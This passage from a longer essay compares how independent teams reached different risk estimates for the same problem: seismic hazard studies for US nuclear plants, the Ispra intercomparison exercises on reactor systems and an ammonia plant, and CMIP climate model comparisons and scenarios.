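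Livermore's team questioned its experts individually, in separate rounds on earthquake sources and ground motion, and then combined their answers. EPRI grouped its geoscientists into teams to judge the sources, but its own analysts chose and weighted the ground motion models. *Imperfect science* (Hanks, 1997) reports that the two studies generally agreed on the median hazard, but the means at individual sites varied considerably, in several cases by a factor of 100 or more.

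Differences in hazard estimates carry through to estimates of a plant's risk. Analysts at Sandia combined a model of the Surry plant in Virginia with each set of curves, using methods described in *Procedures for the External Event Core Damage Frequency Analyses for NUREG-1150* (Bohn and Lambright, 1990). Their estimate was 116 earthquake-caused core damage events per million reactor-years with Livermore's curves and 25 with EPRI's. For Millstone 3 in Connecticut, NRC staff got 6 events per million reactor-years from the owner's hazard curves and 100 from the interim Livermore curves in *Seismic Hazard Characterization of the Eastern United States* (Bernreuter, Savy and colleagues, 1984). The plant examinations in the previous section differed in both plant and team, but here different teams assessed the same sites.

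The medians could agree while the means did not because one extreme opinion can move a mean much more than a median. Suppose five experts put the yearly chance of some level of shaking at 4, 8, 10, 15 and 1,000 in a million. Their median is 10 and their mean is about 207. Without the fifth expert, both are about 9.

The US Department of Energy, which runs its own nuclear facilities, compared the two studies in *Risk Engineering Inc Summary Issues* (1992) and found that Livermore had used many more ground motion models than EPRI, covering a much wider range of opinion. In *Seismic Working Group Meeting of March 11, 1991*, reviewers were concerned that one ground motion expert could dominate Livermore's highest curves, especially at sites on rock. That expert had built a model for the East from western data, a method critics questioned. The reviewers also thought that EPRI might have understated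 the uncertainty about how shaking fades with distance. If both criticisms were right, Livermore's mean was too high and EPRI's too low.

The department's working group declined to use either study's mean. As an interim solution, it took the median, because that was the most stable figure, and raised it by a correction factor drawn from both studies. But a median is stable because it ignores how far the extreme opinions lie from the rest, which is an advantage only if those opinions are wrong. The studies had also consulted some of the same experts, so their agreement on the median is weak evidence that it was accurate.

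The evidence suggests that the methods of choosing and questioning experts and combining their judgments caused much of the gap between the two studies, but it does not show that they caused all of it. Budnitz and colleagues write in their abstract that differences between hazard studies "are due to procedural rather than technical differences." In their account of the Livermore and EPRI studies, however, they list both inputs and procedures among the key reasons and concede that nobody found a completely satisfactory explanation, despite several comparisons and new studies at individual sites. They chose not to search the two studies for errors. The dispute over western data was also partly scientific, since experts can reasonably disagree about how far California's earthquakes are a guide to Virginia's.

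### Proponents, evaluators and integrators

The NRC, the Department of Energy and EPRI formed the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) in 1993. Its seven members, chaired by Robert Budnitz, set out two principles in their 1997 report. The inputs to a study should represent the views of the whole informed technical community, including how widely those views differ, and someone must take responsibility for the combined result. In past studies, responsibility had been spread so thinly that some experts felt no connection to the final numbers.

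The committee distinguished four expert roles. A proponent argues for a particular hypothesis. An evaluator weighs all the competing hypotheses, including ones the evaluator dislikes. A resource expert knows a particular data set or method, such as the map of a nearby fault. A technical integrator, which can be a person or a team, combines these contributions into a weighted range of interpretations and takes responsibility for it. In the committee's example, a geologist argues that ancient soil disturbances in the Wabash Valley show that large earthquakes strike there every 250 to 500 years. The integrator asks how the geologist knows the earthquakes were large, how uncertain their dates are and what other specialists think, and then decides how much weight to give the claim.

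Studies come in four levels, which rise in cost and in the involvement of outside experts.

| Level | How the study reaches its inputs |
|---|---|
| 1 | The integrator weighs published models, using the literature and experience |
| 2 | The integrator also contacts proponents and resource experts to understand their positions |
| 3 | The integrator brings proponents and resource experts together to debate, then weighs the alternatives |
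| 4 | A technical facilitator/integrator runs a panel of evaluators, elicits their judgments formally and combines them |

A sponsor picks the level according to how uncertain and contentious an issue is, how much it affects the hazard, how much money is available, and how interested regulators are. The largest studies can cost more than a million dollars. A sponsor can also mix levels, for instance by holding Level 3 workshops on the Wabash Valley earthquakes and handling everything else at Level 1.

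In a Level 3 workshop, the integrator keeps the debate on the questions that most affect the hazard. At Level 4, each evaluator also gives a personal assessment and then estimates the range of views the wider community would hold if it had seen the same data and heard the same arguments. The facilitator tries to find out whether experts disagree about a hypothesis, a data set or the size of an uncertainty, because some disagreements turn out to be misunderstandings. Experts also see the calculated results before they commit to their numbers. For example, an expert who separately estimates the overall rate of earthquakes and the ratio of small to large ones may not notice that the two estimates together imply a large earthquake every few decades.

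The committee asked experts to agree only that a given distribution of views fairly represented the community. It did not expect them to agree on one model, and it warned against pushing them to. Its trial workshops on ground motion offer some evidence that agreeing on a distribution is easier. The experts gave diverse answers when asked which single model they would use, even after long discussion, but they chose very similar weights when asked to weight all the models. Group pressure, a danger the committee described, might partly explain the similarity, and similar weights are not necessarily correct.

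Outliers were still difficult to handle because, with fixed equal weights, one expert could largely determine the final hazard estimate, as the Livermore dispute had shown. The committee preferred equal weights where the discussion had gone well enough to justify them, but allowed the facilitator to give less weight to a view that misrepresented the community. This gives the facilitator considerable power, and outliers are sometimes right, particularly in regions with few large earthquakes to test theories against.

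Peer reviewers are the main check on that power. Budnitz and colleagues recommend participatory review, in which reviewers follow the project throughout and examine both the earth science and the team's use of experts. The team can then correct mistakes midway, whereas a review of the finished draft may force it to redo months of work. However, reviewers who help steer a project may lose some of their objectivity.

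The NRC added practical guidance in 2012 with NUREG-2117, which draws on 15 years of studies under the procedure. It added more in 2018 with *Updated Implementation Guidelines for SSHAC Hazard Studies* (NUREG-2213), by Ake, Munson and colleagues.

The committee set a lenient test for its own success. Independent groups following the guidance should get "comparable" results, meaning results whose broad uncertainty ranges overlap. If one team's range ran from 1 to 100 in a million and another's from 5 to 500, they would pass, although the second team's figures are five times as high. This loose form of reproducibility concerns two teams at one site, so it would not help anyone decide which of two sites is more dangerous. Comparing sites requires more than this procedure, which leaves participants free to choose different sources, models and weights.

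### One source model for the region

Between April 2008 and December 2011, the sponsors of the SSHAC procedure ran a Level 3 study of earthquake sources for the whole region and published it as NRC's *Central and Eastern United States Seismic Source Characterization for Nuclear Facilities* (2012) (NUREG-2115). One integrator team worked from a common database and recorded the data it considered. Power Magazine reported that the data covered earthquakes from 1568 to 2008. The model includes a range of technical interpretations, so a plant that uses it gets a family of hazard curves rather than one.

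The NRC already had reason to think that the older estimates were too low. It had set the level of protection for new plants by looking at existing ones. At 29 eastern sites, the typical yearly chance of shaking stronger than the plants were designed for was about 1 in 100,000. According to the NRC's *Issue 199*, preliminary work by the US Geological Survey in 2004 suggested that this figure had risen to 6 or 7 in 100,000, mainly because seismologists had changed their ground motion models. A 2010 NRC assessment found that at some plants the chance of such shaking, though still low, was larger than previously estimated. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Design and Seismic Safety Considerations* (2011), the NRC chose 27 reactors for priority reviews in March 2011, the month of the Fukushima disaster.

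After Fukushima, the NRC had plant owners reassess their earthquake hazard. Eastern owners could combine the new source model with a ground motion model for the region and an analysis of the soil and rock under their plant. They then compared the result with the shaking assumed in the plant's original design. If the new estimate was too high, the owner had to evaluate the risk, generally through a seismic PRA, and the NRC used the result to decide whether to require changes. *Seismic Hazard Evaluations for U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (Munson, Ake and colleagues, 2021) compiles the hazard results for each site. Because the owners and the NRC could start from the same sources, they could limit their disagreements to the remaining steps. A difference between two plants' hazards was also more likely to reflect location and local ground than the choice of experts. Owners could not have assumed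 this when comparing a Livermore result with an EPRI one.

The drawback is that a mistake in the source model now affects every plant that uses it, so errors are correlated across plants. For example, if the model gave one zone half its true earthquake rate, plants there could look safer than plants elsewhere that face less danger. Including a wide range of interpretations reduces this problem only if the integrator team gave enough weight to the right one.

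The 29 sites are a real example of such shared errors. If the newer ground motion models are right, the older estimates were too low at many sites at once. The NRC's standard for new plants rested on the same estimates, so it was in doubt too. Keeping the limit at 1 in 100,000 would have required new plants to withstand much stronger shaking than existing ones. Raising it to 6 in 100,000 would have treated old and new plants alike, but allowed six times the chance the NRC had originally accepted.

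The warning came from the Geological Survey's separate work on earthquake hazard, which is a reason to keep at least one independent model even after an industry has settled on a shared one. An independent model helps only where it does not rely on the same assumptions. When a shared model becomes outdated, so do all the estimates based on it. The NRC notes that a newer ground motion model for eastern North America, NGA-East, appeared after its staff had developed their site evaluations, so estimates for many plants could shift at once again.

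## Nuclear and chemical plants: what happened when several teams analysed the same plant

The Livermore and EPRI studies produced two sets of answers for the same sites, but they were not planned as an experiment. In an intercomparison exercise, organizers give several teams the same plant and documents, so any differences in their results come from the teams and their methods. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre at Ispra, Italy, began running such exercises on nuclear plants in the 1980s and later turned to chemical plants. Its records are the most direct evidence on whether risk estimates are reproducible and which kinds of agreement improve them.

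### Reactor systems and their operators

*Insights from the benchmark exercises and impact on methodological development* (Poucet, 1991) reviewed four nuclear exercises at Ispra, which covered the reliability of a safety system, common-cause failure, human error and the modelling of accident sequences.

A common-cause failure disables several parts meant to back each other up, as when a maintenance crew fits the wrong seal to two pumps. For two pumps that each fail 1% of the time, the chance of losing both is 0.01% without common causes, about 0.06% if 5% of each pump's failures also disable the other, and about 0.11% if 10% do. Analysts rarely have enough failure records to know how many failures are shared, so two competent teams could easily differ by a factor of two, or of ten if one of them ignores common causes. According to *European benchmark exercise on common cause failure analysis*,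 ten teams worked on the same set of common-cause problems for the emergency water supply of the Grohnde reactor in Germany. The organizers hoped that the series of exercises would eventually lead to consensus procedures.

Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002) recall in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments* that, in the exercise on system reliability, individual teams' error ranges were significantly narrower than the spread of best estimates across the teams. A reader with only one team's study would therefore have been too confident, even after taking its stated uncertainty into account.

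Most such exercises compare analysts only with one another. The International HRA Empirical Study also compared them with real crews. HRA stands for human reliability analysis, the estimation of how often people make mistakes. *Conclusions on Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Methods*, by Forester, Dang and colleagues, describes how 13 teams of analysts predicted how 14 crews would perform in a control-room simulator run by the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The teams made predictions for nine actions after a pipe burst in a steam generator and four after the loss of the normal water supply. An independent group then compared the predictions with the crews' performance, and the NRC published the full results in 2014 as NUREG-2127.

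*Model, Method, and Data Issues in Human Reliability Analysis (HRA)* reports that the methods' results differed from the experiment's by "close to three digits", which apparently means nearly a thousandfold. Analysts approached the task differently because the methods lacked clear guidance.

Fourteen crews are too few to test small probabilities. Even if all of them complete a task, the true chance of failure could be as high as 19%, since at that rate 14 successes in a row would happen about one time in 20. The simulator runs therefore could not show whether a prediction of 1% was more accurate than one of 0.01%. They are a better test of whether the actions analysts rated hardest were also hardest for the crews.

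Most of the teams at Halden used different methods, so the study could not easily separate the effect of the method from that of the analyst. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (NUREG-2156; Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016) repeated the experiment at an American plant's training simulator. At least two teams used each method, as *Assessment of HRA method predictions against operating crew performance* (2019) explains, so researchers could see which parts of a method different people applied differently. The teams' diaries showed that analysts varied widely in how much time they spent. The NRC and EPRI later developed a new method, IDHEAS, partly to reduce the variation between analysts. A shared method evidently leaves room for differences if users must decide for themselves how deeply to study a scenario.

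### Seven teams at an ammonia plant

In the Joint Research Centre's first chemical exercise, from 1988 to 1990, 11 teams analysed an ammonia plant. The exercise's organizers, Amendola, Contini and Ziomas, published the results in 1992. Markert, Nivolianitou and Christou (2000), in *ASSURANCE*, write that the teams' final results differed very widely, but that the exercise could not trace the causes in enough detail. The ASSURANCE project (1998–2001) tried to do so.

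Lauridsen and colleagues, coordinating from Ispra and from Risø National Laboratory in Denmark, gave seven teams another ammonia plant to analyse. The teams came from research institutes, a university, a consultancy and the British safety regulator. The site had a refrigerated tank holding 15,000 tonnes, ten smaller pressurized tanks, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks. All the teams received the same documents, visited the site once and shared the answers to their questions. The coordinators invented the surroundings, partly to hide the plant's identity, and put more people near it than lived there so that differences between the teams' results would show.

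Each team then used its own method. Six calculated probabilities, and their results differed enough to change decisions about land use. For example, the Dutch limit for new plants is a one-in-a-million yearly chance of death for someone who is always at a given spot. Five teams produced comparable maps of this risk. The average radius of the area above the limit ranged from 820 to 1,676 metres, so the largest area was about four times the size of the smallest.

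The seventh team counted barriers, meaning the number of independent failures that must coincide to cause an accident. It ranked the rupture of a truck's tank among the most likely accidents, while the other six ranked it as the least likely. It also ranked a break at the ship unloading arm among the least likely, although four of the six ranked it as the most likely. Counting barriers does not measure how strong each one is. The other six teams agreed fairly well on the most and least likely accidents even where their frequency estimates differed widely, so their results were more useful for ranking one plant's hazards than for comparing its risk with a limit.

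The coordinators found that the teams disagreed partly because they had used different values for simple facts about the plant. The coordinators then fixed the length of the pipes under study, the hours of use and the number of deliveries, and asked the teams to recalculate. For each accident, the table gives the highest frequency estimate divided by the lowest.

| Accident | Before common assumptions | After common assumptions |
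|---|---|---|
| 10-inch pipe breaks | 20,000 | 6 |
| 4-inch pipe from a pressurized tank breaks | 6,800 | 44 |
| 20-inch pipe breaks | 100 | 15 |
| 8-inch feed pipe breaks | 42 | 26 |
| 4-inch pipe to the fertilizer plant breaks | 12 | 19 |
| Ship unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 1,400 | 620 |
| Truck unloading arm breaks or disconnects | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Refrigerated tank ruptures | 100 | 50 |
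| Pressurized tank ruptures | 26 | 33 |
| Ship's tank ruptures | 250 | 250 |
| Truck's tank ruptures | 150 | 3,100 |

The spread narrowed for seven of the eleven accidents. Lauridsen and colleagues describe what remained as basically a factor of ten to a hundred, with the truck unloading arm as the exception. That is generous, since three other accidents still differed by more than a factor of 200. The truck's tank got worse because one team's estimate rose more than 600-fold, a jump that the report does not explain. (Its first figure fits a tank failure rate scaled to about ten hours a year on site. The agreed 15 hours should have raised it by only half.)

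The teams' assumptions about the 10-inch pipe ranged from 10 to 900 metres for its length, and from 20 hours a year to continuous for its use. A few more conversations with the plant's staff might have settled both points without restricting anyone's choice of method.

Agreeing on a length for the feed pipe was more questionable. Two teams had used 966 metres, the whole stretch inside the site. When all the teams adopted 10 metres, just after the pipe comes above ground, every team's estimate fell, by amounts from about sixfold to more than a hundredfold. The teams had no new information about the pipe. Whether 10 metres was right depends on whether the scenario was meant to cover a break at that spot or anywhere on the line, and the estimates would have agreed just as closely if the shared assumption had been wrong.

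### Where the rest of the spread came from

The coordinators rated how much each source of variation affected the calculated risk, and they gave the definition of the scenario the highest rating. Differences between the teams' lists of hazards mattered less, because every team had found the most important ones. Some teams took a "catastrophic rupture" of the refrigerated tank to mean that all its contents escaped at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank broke and the outer concrete wall held the liquid, so that ammonia escaped only by evaporating through the damaged roof. One team assumed that 40% of the roof had failed. The distance at which the gas would kill 1% of people ranged from 250 to 4,755 metres. The teams also meant different things by words such as "likely", a problem that AI developers' ratings share.

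The teams' physical models differed most where scientists knew least. If a ship's tank broke open, some of the ammonia would dissolve in the water and some would evaporate. The teams' estimates of the share that would evaporate ranged from 8% to 60%. In a light wind and stable air, their estimates of the same lethal distance ranged from 65 metres to 10 kilometres. But for outflow through a short pipe attached to a tank, they used the same textbook equation and differed only in one coefficient.

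Researchers can reduce this kind of disagreement through experiments. Modelling teams have since tested their gas-dispersion models against data from two series of ammonia release trials, Desert Tortoise and FLADIS, in preparation for larger releases.

Two teams took their failure rates for the refrigerated tank from the same reference work but chose figures that differed by a factor of 50, one rupture in 2 million years and one in 100 million years. They had either interpreted the tank's design differently or disagreed about which entry applied. A rule that specified the source but not the entry would not have prevented this difference.

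Analysts' judgment mattered most for the truck unloading arm. One team split the accident into a mechanical break, a truck moving off too soon, a defective joint and a badly connected one. Only the mechanical break had general failure data, so the team guessed how often the other three happen. Those guesses made up most of its estimate of about one accident in 500 years, which was 350 times the next highest. Without this team, the estimates would have spanned a factor of 40. Lauridsen and colleagues call the figure exceptionally pessimistic, and it may be, but drivers do sometimes pull away while connected, and an estimate based only on mechanical breaks would leave this out.

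These causes are hard to separate completely. The teams had divided the accidents into different component events, so the coordinators could not run every team's risk model on identical data to measure the effect of the model's structure. They could measure only the effect of the parameters, and they described the other effects in words. They used the term "operational" uncertainty for everything that came from analysts' choices, habits and national customs rather than from gaps in knowledge.

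The spread in estimates did not always affect the verdict. For accidents expected once in 100,000 years, the teams' estimates of the number of people affected ranged from 20 to 2,000, but the Dutch limit at that frequency is 10 deaths. Every team that calculated this risk found that the plant exceeded the limit, although the invented population made that outcome likely. Even a hundredfold disagreement does not change the verdict if all the estimates fall on the same side of the limit, so the spread matters most for plants close to it.

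### A compulsory program in the Netherlands

Lauridsen and colleagues concluded that efforts to harmonize procedures should be based on exercises like theirs. Regulators can harmonize to different degrees. For the Joint Research Centre's *Handbook of scenarios for assessing major chemical accident risks*, eight teams from European authorities assessed two fictitious sites using common reference scenarios. Fabbri, Jirsa and Contini (2007) chose a single program, ARIPAR, for their *Benchmark Exercise in Quantitative Area Risk Assessment* to make results easier to compare. National authorities' teams then reviewed the same existing risk analysis of a plant, so that the remaining variation would come from the reviewers.

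The Netherlands legally required calculations for land-use decisions around hazardous plants to follow a prescribed manual and use one program, SAFETI-NL. The manual standardizes the accidents and failure rates, and the program supplies the physical models.

ASSURANCE came before this rule, so it can only suggest how much of the spread the rule removes. Two of the seven teams already worked in a similar way. They divided the plant into sections and looked up a general frequency for each kind of leak, without crediting the plant's own safety measures. Under common assumptions, their figures were within about a factor of six of each other for seven of the eleven accidents, but still differed about 30-fold on the pressurized tanks and more than 300-fold on the truck's tank. If both teams had been required to use one table that made clear which entry applied, most of these gaps should have closed.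 Using one set of physical models would also have removed the disagreement over how much ammonia evaporates from water.

Making everyone use the same program is not enough. According to Lauridsen and colleagues, different analysts have often got significantly different results from the same computer code. The consultancy Technica planned a similar test in the 1988–1990 exercise. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's research database, it would run its program SAFETI, the parent of the Dutch version, once with the default settings and once with more detailed data prepared by hand. Analysts who use the same program still have to decide how to represent the plant in it, and the teams' different readings of pipe lengths and hours of use had produced the 20,000-fold gap in ASSURANCE. Much of the benefit of the Dutch approach must therefore come from the manual.

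Critics object that using a single program hides uncertainty without removing it. Suppose SAFETI-NL gives a distance of 820 metres for a plant like the one in ASSURANCE. A planner who sees only that figure has no reason to suspect that another respectable team would calculate 1,676 metres, and if the larger figure is right, people will live inside a zone that should be empty. Scientists also know no more than before about how ammonia behaves on water, even though every consultant now reports the same distance. Users can't count on research to have settled whether that distance is right, because, as Goerlandt, Khakzad and Reniers (2017) point out in *Validity and validation of safety-related quantitative risk analysis*, there is much less academic work on the validity of such analyses than their wide use would suggest.

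The reply is that land-use decisions have to treat people equally. Without the rule, one of two identical plants might have to give up building land because its owner hired a cautious consultant, and owners would have a reason to look for a lenient one. A government can also set its limit to suit the prescribed method, for example by accepting a higher calculated risk if it knows the method tends to overstate distances.

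This defence works best for similar plants, because an adjusted limit can compensate only for an error that is about the same at every plant. If the program is accurate for pressurized tanks but greatly underestimates the danger from spills on water, an ammonia port can look safer than an inland depot even though it is more dangerous. A regulator can find such errors only by comparing the program with other models or with experiments.

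## Climate science: many models run on common scenarios

Climate scientists can compare dozens of models built by different research groups, while Dutch planners see the output of one compulsory program. The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) gives every group the same experiments and input data, and the groups publish their results in one format. Groups must run their models on this common data to take part, whereas the ASSURANCE coordinators could not run every team's risk model on identical data.

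### The core experiments

A climate model is a program that divides the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice into cells and calculates how heat, air and water move between them. Many clouds are smaller than a cell, and modelling groups approximate them in different ways, so their models respond differently to the same change. In 1989 groups made the first coordinated comparison by feeding observed sea temperatures and sea ice into models of the atmosphere alone, according to *AIMIP Phase 1* (2026). The World Climate Research Programme formally established the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) in 1995 to compare coupled models, which also simulate the ocean. Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues expect more than 30 modelling centres to contribute to the current seventh phase, CMIP7 (*Guest post*, 2026).

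To enter, a group must run a core set of experiments known as the DECK (Diagnostic, Evaluation and Characterization of Klima, the German word for climate). *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track* (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) describes the current version.

| Experiment | What every group does | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Keeps conditions at 1850 levels for about 400 years | Natural fluctuations, and any drift in the model |
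| Sudden increase | Quadruples carbon dioxide at once and runs on for 300 years | How much the model eventually warms |
| Gradual increase | Raises carbon dioxide by 1% a year for 150 years | How fast the model warms |
| Historical | Simulates 1850 to 2021 | How well the model matches the observed climate |
| Atmosphere only | Uses observed sea temperatures from 1979 to 2021 | Errors that do not come from the simulated ocean |
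| Fixed ocean | Holds sea temperatures constant for 30 years and changes only the gases and other human influences | How much extra heat these trap in the model |

CMIP supplies common data on past greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions, sunlight and land use. Its public archive accepts output only in a standard form, so outside researchers can analyse many models without learning a new file format for each. Developers of AI-based climate models adopted CMIP's formats for their own comparison, and *AIMIP Phase 1* reports the first results. CMIP also inspired exoplanet researchers' framework for comparing models, described in *The CUISINES Framework for Conducting Exoplanet Model Intercomparison Projects, Version 1.0* (2024).

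### What common inputs reveal and hide

If every group quadruples carbon dioxide in its model, differences in warming must come from the models or from chance. A single model's results vary slightly with the weather it starts from, so the organizers recommend at least five runs of each future scenario to help analysts tell chance from differences between models.

Researchers can then trace the difference to parts of the model. To a first approximation:

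eventual warming = extra heat trapped ÷ extra heat lost to space per degree of warming

Suppose, with invented numbers, that doubling carbon dioxide makes model A trap an extra 3.5 watts per square metre, and A loses 1 watt more for each degree it warms. It warms by 3.5°C. Model B traps 4 watts and loses only 0.8 watts per degree, so it warms by 5°C. If B trapped only as much heat as A, it would still warm by about 4.4°C. Most of the gap therefore comes from B losing less heat per degree, so its developers know to look at processes that control that loss, such as clouds. The fixed-ocean experiments, which CMIP made compulsory only in its seventh phase, measure the heat trapped. Taylor (2012) listed this kind of diagnosis, finding out why "similarly forced models produce a range of responses," among the aims of the fifth phase.

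A common input can also hide uncertainty. In earlier phases, every group that simulated the future used the same carbon dioxide concentrations, which a separate carbon-cycle model had calculated from emissions. The spread of results therefore did not include the uncertainty about how much carbon dioxide forests and oceans will absorb in a warmer world, and the models agreed more closely than the state of knowledge justified.

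In CMIP7, groups whose models can simulate the carbon cycle calculate carbon dioxide concentrations from emissions. Their results are harder to compare because the concentrations differ between models. In CMIP6 historical runs done this way, the simulated concentrations for 2014 ranged from 15 parts per million too low to 20 too high. CMIP therefore asks these groups to run at least one scenario twice, once from emissions and once with the common concentrations, to show how much of the difference between models comes from the carbon cycle.

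### Seven futures without odds

Every group needs an emissions path to simulate the future climate. Teams of economists and energy researchers produce these paths with integrated assessment models, which simulate how energy use, land use and policy might develop. In the early 2010s researchers developed the Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs), which are numbered by the extra heating around 2100 in watts per square metre. The highest was RCP8.5. Later scenarios combined heating levels with the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs), five storylines about population, economic growth and international cooperation. SSP5-8.5, for example, combines development based on fossil fuels with the same heating level as RCP8.5.

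CMIP7 replaces these with seven scenarios named after their emissions. ScenarioMIP, the team that designs them, published the design in April 2026, and groups made the first model runs that spring. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, reports that ScenarioMIP released the emissions data on 1 September and that the first results from full climate models should follow later in 2026. His estimates so far come from FaIR, a much simpler climate model, which he ran in 841 versions to cover the uncertainty.

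| Scenario | Emissions | Carbon dioxide, 2024–2100 (billion tonnes) | Warming in 2100, °C (5–95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | As high as plausible, with climate policies rolled back | 3,820 | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | High until mid-century, then net zero by 2100 | 2,566 | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
| Medium | Current policies frozen at 2025 levels | 2,814 | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Medium until 2040, then net zero by 2100 | 1,757 | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
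| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | 673 | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Very Low | Back to about 1.5°C by 2100, with as little overshoot as plausible | 310 | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |
| Low-to-Negative | Larger overshoot of 1.5°C, then net removal of greenhouse gases | 384 | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |

The ranges for the High and Medium scenarios overlap heavily, but a version of FaIR that warms too much will do so under both, so it can still show that High is worse.

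*The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O’Neill and colleagues, 2026) assigns no probabilities to its seven scenarios. Other researchers have published probabilities for future emissions, but Van Vuuren and colleagues say these depend on methodological choices and subjective judgments that the community does not widely share. They require only that each scenario be plausible, meaning that its likelihood is not negligible, and acknowledge that this is also subjective. They designed the High and Very Low scenarios to be at the edges of what is plausible, so they expect people to consider these less likely than the scenarios in between. All seven scenarios assume that climate damage does not affect the economy or emissions, an assumption that matters most for High.

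CMIP's results therefore estimate how much the planet would warm if emissions followed a given path, but not how likely that path is. A planner who wants a single expected figure has to assign a probability to each path. With probabilities of 10% for High, 60% for Medium and 30% for Low, the expected warming is 2.6°C. With 40%, 50% and 10%, it is almost 3°C. Climate modellers don't need to settle these probabilities to compare their models, but anyone calculating a total risk or testing it against a risk threshold does.

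ScenarioMIP asked for several versions of each scenario and chose one as the standard. The seven standard versions come from seven different integrated assessment models, so the difference between High and Medium reflects both the policies and the teams that modelled them, much as the American plant examinations mixed differences between plants with differences between analysts. Researchers can check how much the modelling team matters by comparing the alternative versions of a scenario.

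### Who decides, and how often

A panel of scientists governs CMIP and controls its core experiments. Research communities design the other experiments, and 40 such groups now work with CMIP. Helene Hewitt of the UK's Met Office and John Dunne of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration led the panel while it designed the seventh phase with help from eight task teams, according to the CMIP International Project Office's *CMIP annual report 2023 2024*.

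ScenarioMIP first met to plan the new scenarios in June 2023. It sent a draft to about 80 advisers late that year, opened a second draft to scientists and users in May 2024, and put the final paper through public review at a journal. The first climate model runs began nearly three years after that first meeting.

Such delays can make a shared scenario out of date before anyone uses it. In the last round, the work from emissions scenarios to final climate runs lasted from 2015 to 2020, so several years of "future" emissions had already happened when the results appeared. For CMIP7, ScenarioMIP matched the scenarios to actual emissions in 2023 and asked the teams to stay close to current trends until 2025.

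CMIP now asks less of modelling centres at once. Its sixth phase endorsed 22 sets of experiments, and centres rushed to finish them in time for the next report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research. Many complained about the burden. In the current phase, only the core experiments are compulsory. A short list of optional experiments, the Assessment Fast Track, serves the IPCC, and the other communities set their own timetables. CMIP publishes each version of its instructions online so that users can see what changed, and it plans to extend the historical data to 2025 during the phase. Every new phase repeats the core experiments, so researchers can compare generations of models.

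Modelling centres still do most of the work, but the researchers who analyse the results get the credit, a mismatch that Dunne and colleagues acknowledge. Some scientists would rather have a permanent service produce the projections that governments need. As Dingley and colleagues noted in May 2026, countries had not agreed when to publish the next IPCC reports, so the modellers were working without a fixed deadline.

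### Models with common ancestors

Agreement among thirty climate models is weaker evidence than it would be if the models were independent. *Climate model genealogy* (Knutti et al., 2013) found that most models in the fifth phase were closely tied to their predecessors, and that some groups also exchanged ideas and code. It warned that this dependence complicates any reading of the combined results "but largely goes unnoticed." *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger et al., 2019) points out that groups also read the same literature and test their models on the same data, which may give nominally different models similar biases.

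Researchers have since sorted 167 atmospheric and climate models into 12 main families by shared code. *Supplement for ‘Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks’* (Kuma, Bender and Jönsson, 2022) counts 3 entries from the CCM family in CMIP's third phase, 17 in the fifth and 32 in the sixth, including the same model at different resolutions. *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity* (Kuma, 2022) describes dependence between models as a bigger problem in the sixth phase than in the fifth, partly because single models contributed more runs.

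Weighting each model family equally, instead of each entry, can change the average projection. Suppose that six of ten entries belong to one family and project 4°C of warming, while the other four come from separate families and project 3°C. The average over the ten entries is 3.6°C, but the average over the five families is 3.2°C.

Neither average is obviously right. Models in the same family can have real differences, since a group can borrow a model and replace all its cloud physics. Groups also copy good code more often than bad code. Knutti and colleagues found that the newer models matched observations better than older generations did and that the poorest models had disappeared. Sharing code may thus have made individual models more accurate but their common errors harder to detect.

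### The models that warmed too fast

Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows from a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC's 2021 assessment gave a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C. According to Carbon Brief's *Guest post* (2022), 18% of the models in CMIP6 had a sensitivity above 5°C, and 27% were more sensitive than any model in the previous phase. Scientists knew from other evidence that these "hot" models were probably wrong. Several reproduced the temperatures of the past century poorly, and those tested on the last ice age simulated it poorly too.

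Until then, the IPCC had mostly weighted the models equally, which critics called "model democracy". This time it used three studies that weighted the models by how well they matched observed warming. It averaged the three results and combined them with a simpler model tuned to the best estimate of climate sensitivity. The IPCC's projections for 2100 were 0.2 to 0.7°C lower than the plain average of the models, depending on the scenario, or 15% to 29% less warming relative to 2015 to 2020.

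The IPCC did this only for global temperature and sea level. Researchers studying local floods or crop failures still had to use the original models, and many kept using the plain average. In *Climate simulations* (2022), Hausfather and colleagues urged them to follow the IPCC. They proposed keeping only models that have warmed by 1.4 to 2.2°C when carbon dioxide doubles in the gradual-increase experiment, after about 70 years. This simple rule removes about 40% of the models and closely reproduces the IPCC's projections.

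A model that warms too fast may still simulate other things well. Drought risk in the American southwest, for example, has little to do with a model's overall sensitivity. In such cases, the same researchers suggest comparing models when each reaches a given level of warming, such as 2°C, whatever the year. Planners can then use every model, but they must find out separately when the world will reach 2°C.

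*Climate impact assessments should not discount 'hot' models* (Bloch-Johnson, Rugenstein and colleagues, 2022) objected to the proposal. One good reason to keep the hot models is that climate sensitivity might really be that high. A Carbon Brief guest article put the chance of a sensitivity above 5°C at more than 5%, and recommended studying the hot models separately as a low-probability danger. That seems the better compromise, because averaging them in inflates the central estimate and deleting them hides the worst case from planners.

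The scientists could learn from comparing the models with one another that the newer ones disagreed more, but they needed evidence from outside the exercise to judge which ones to trust.

### A worst case that people took for a forecast

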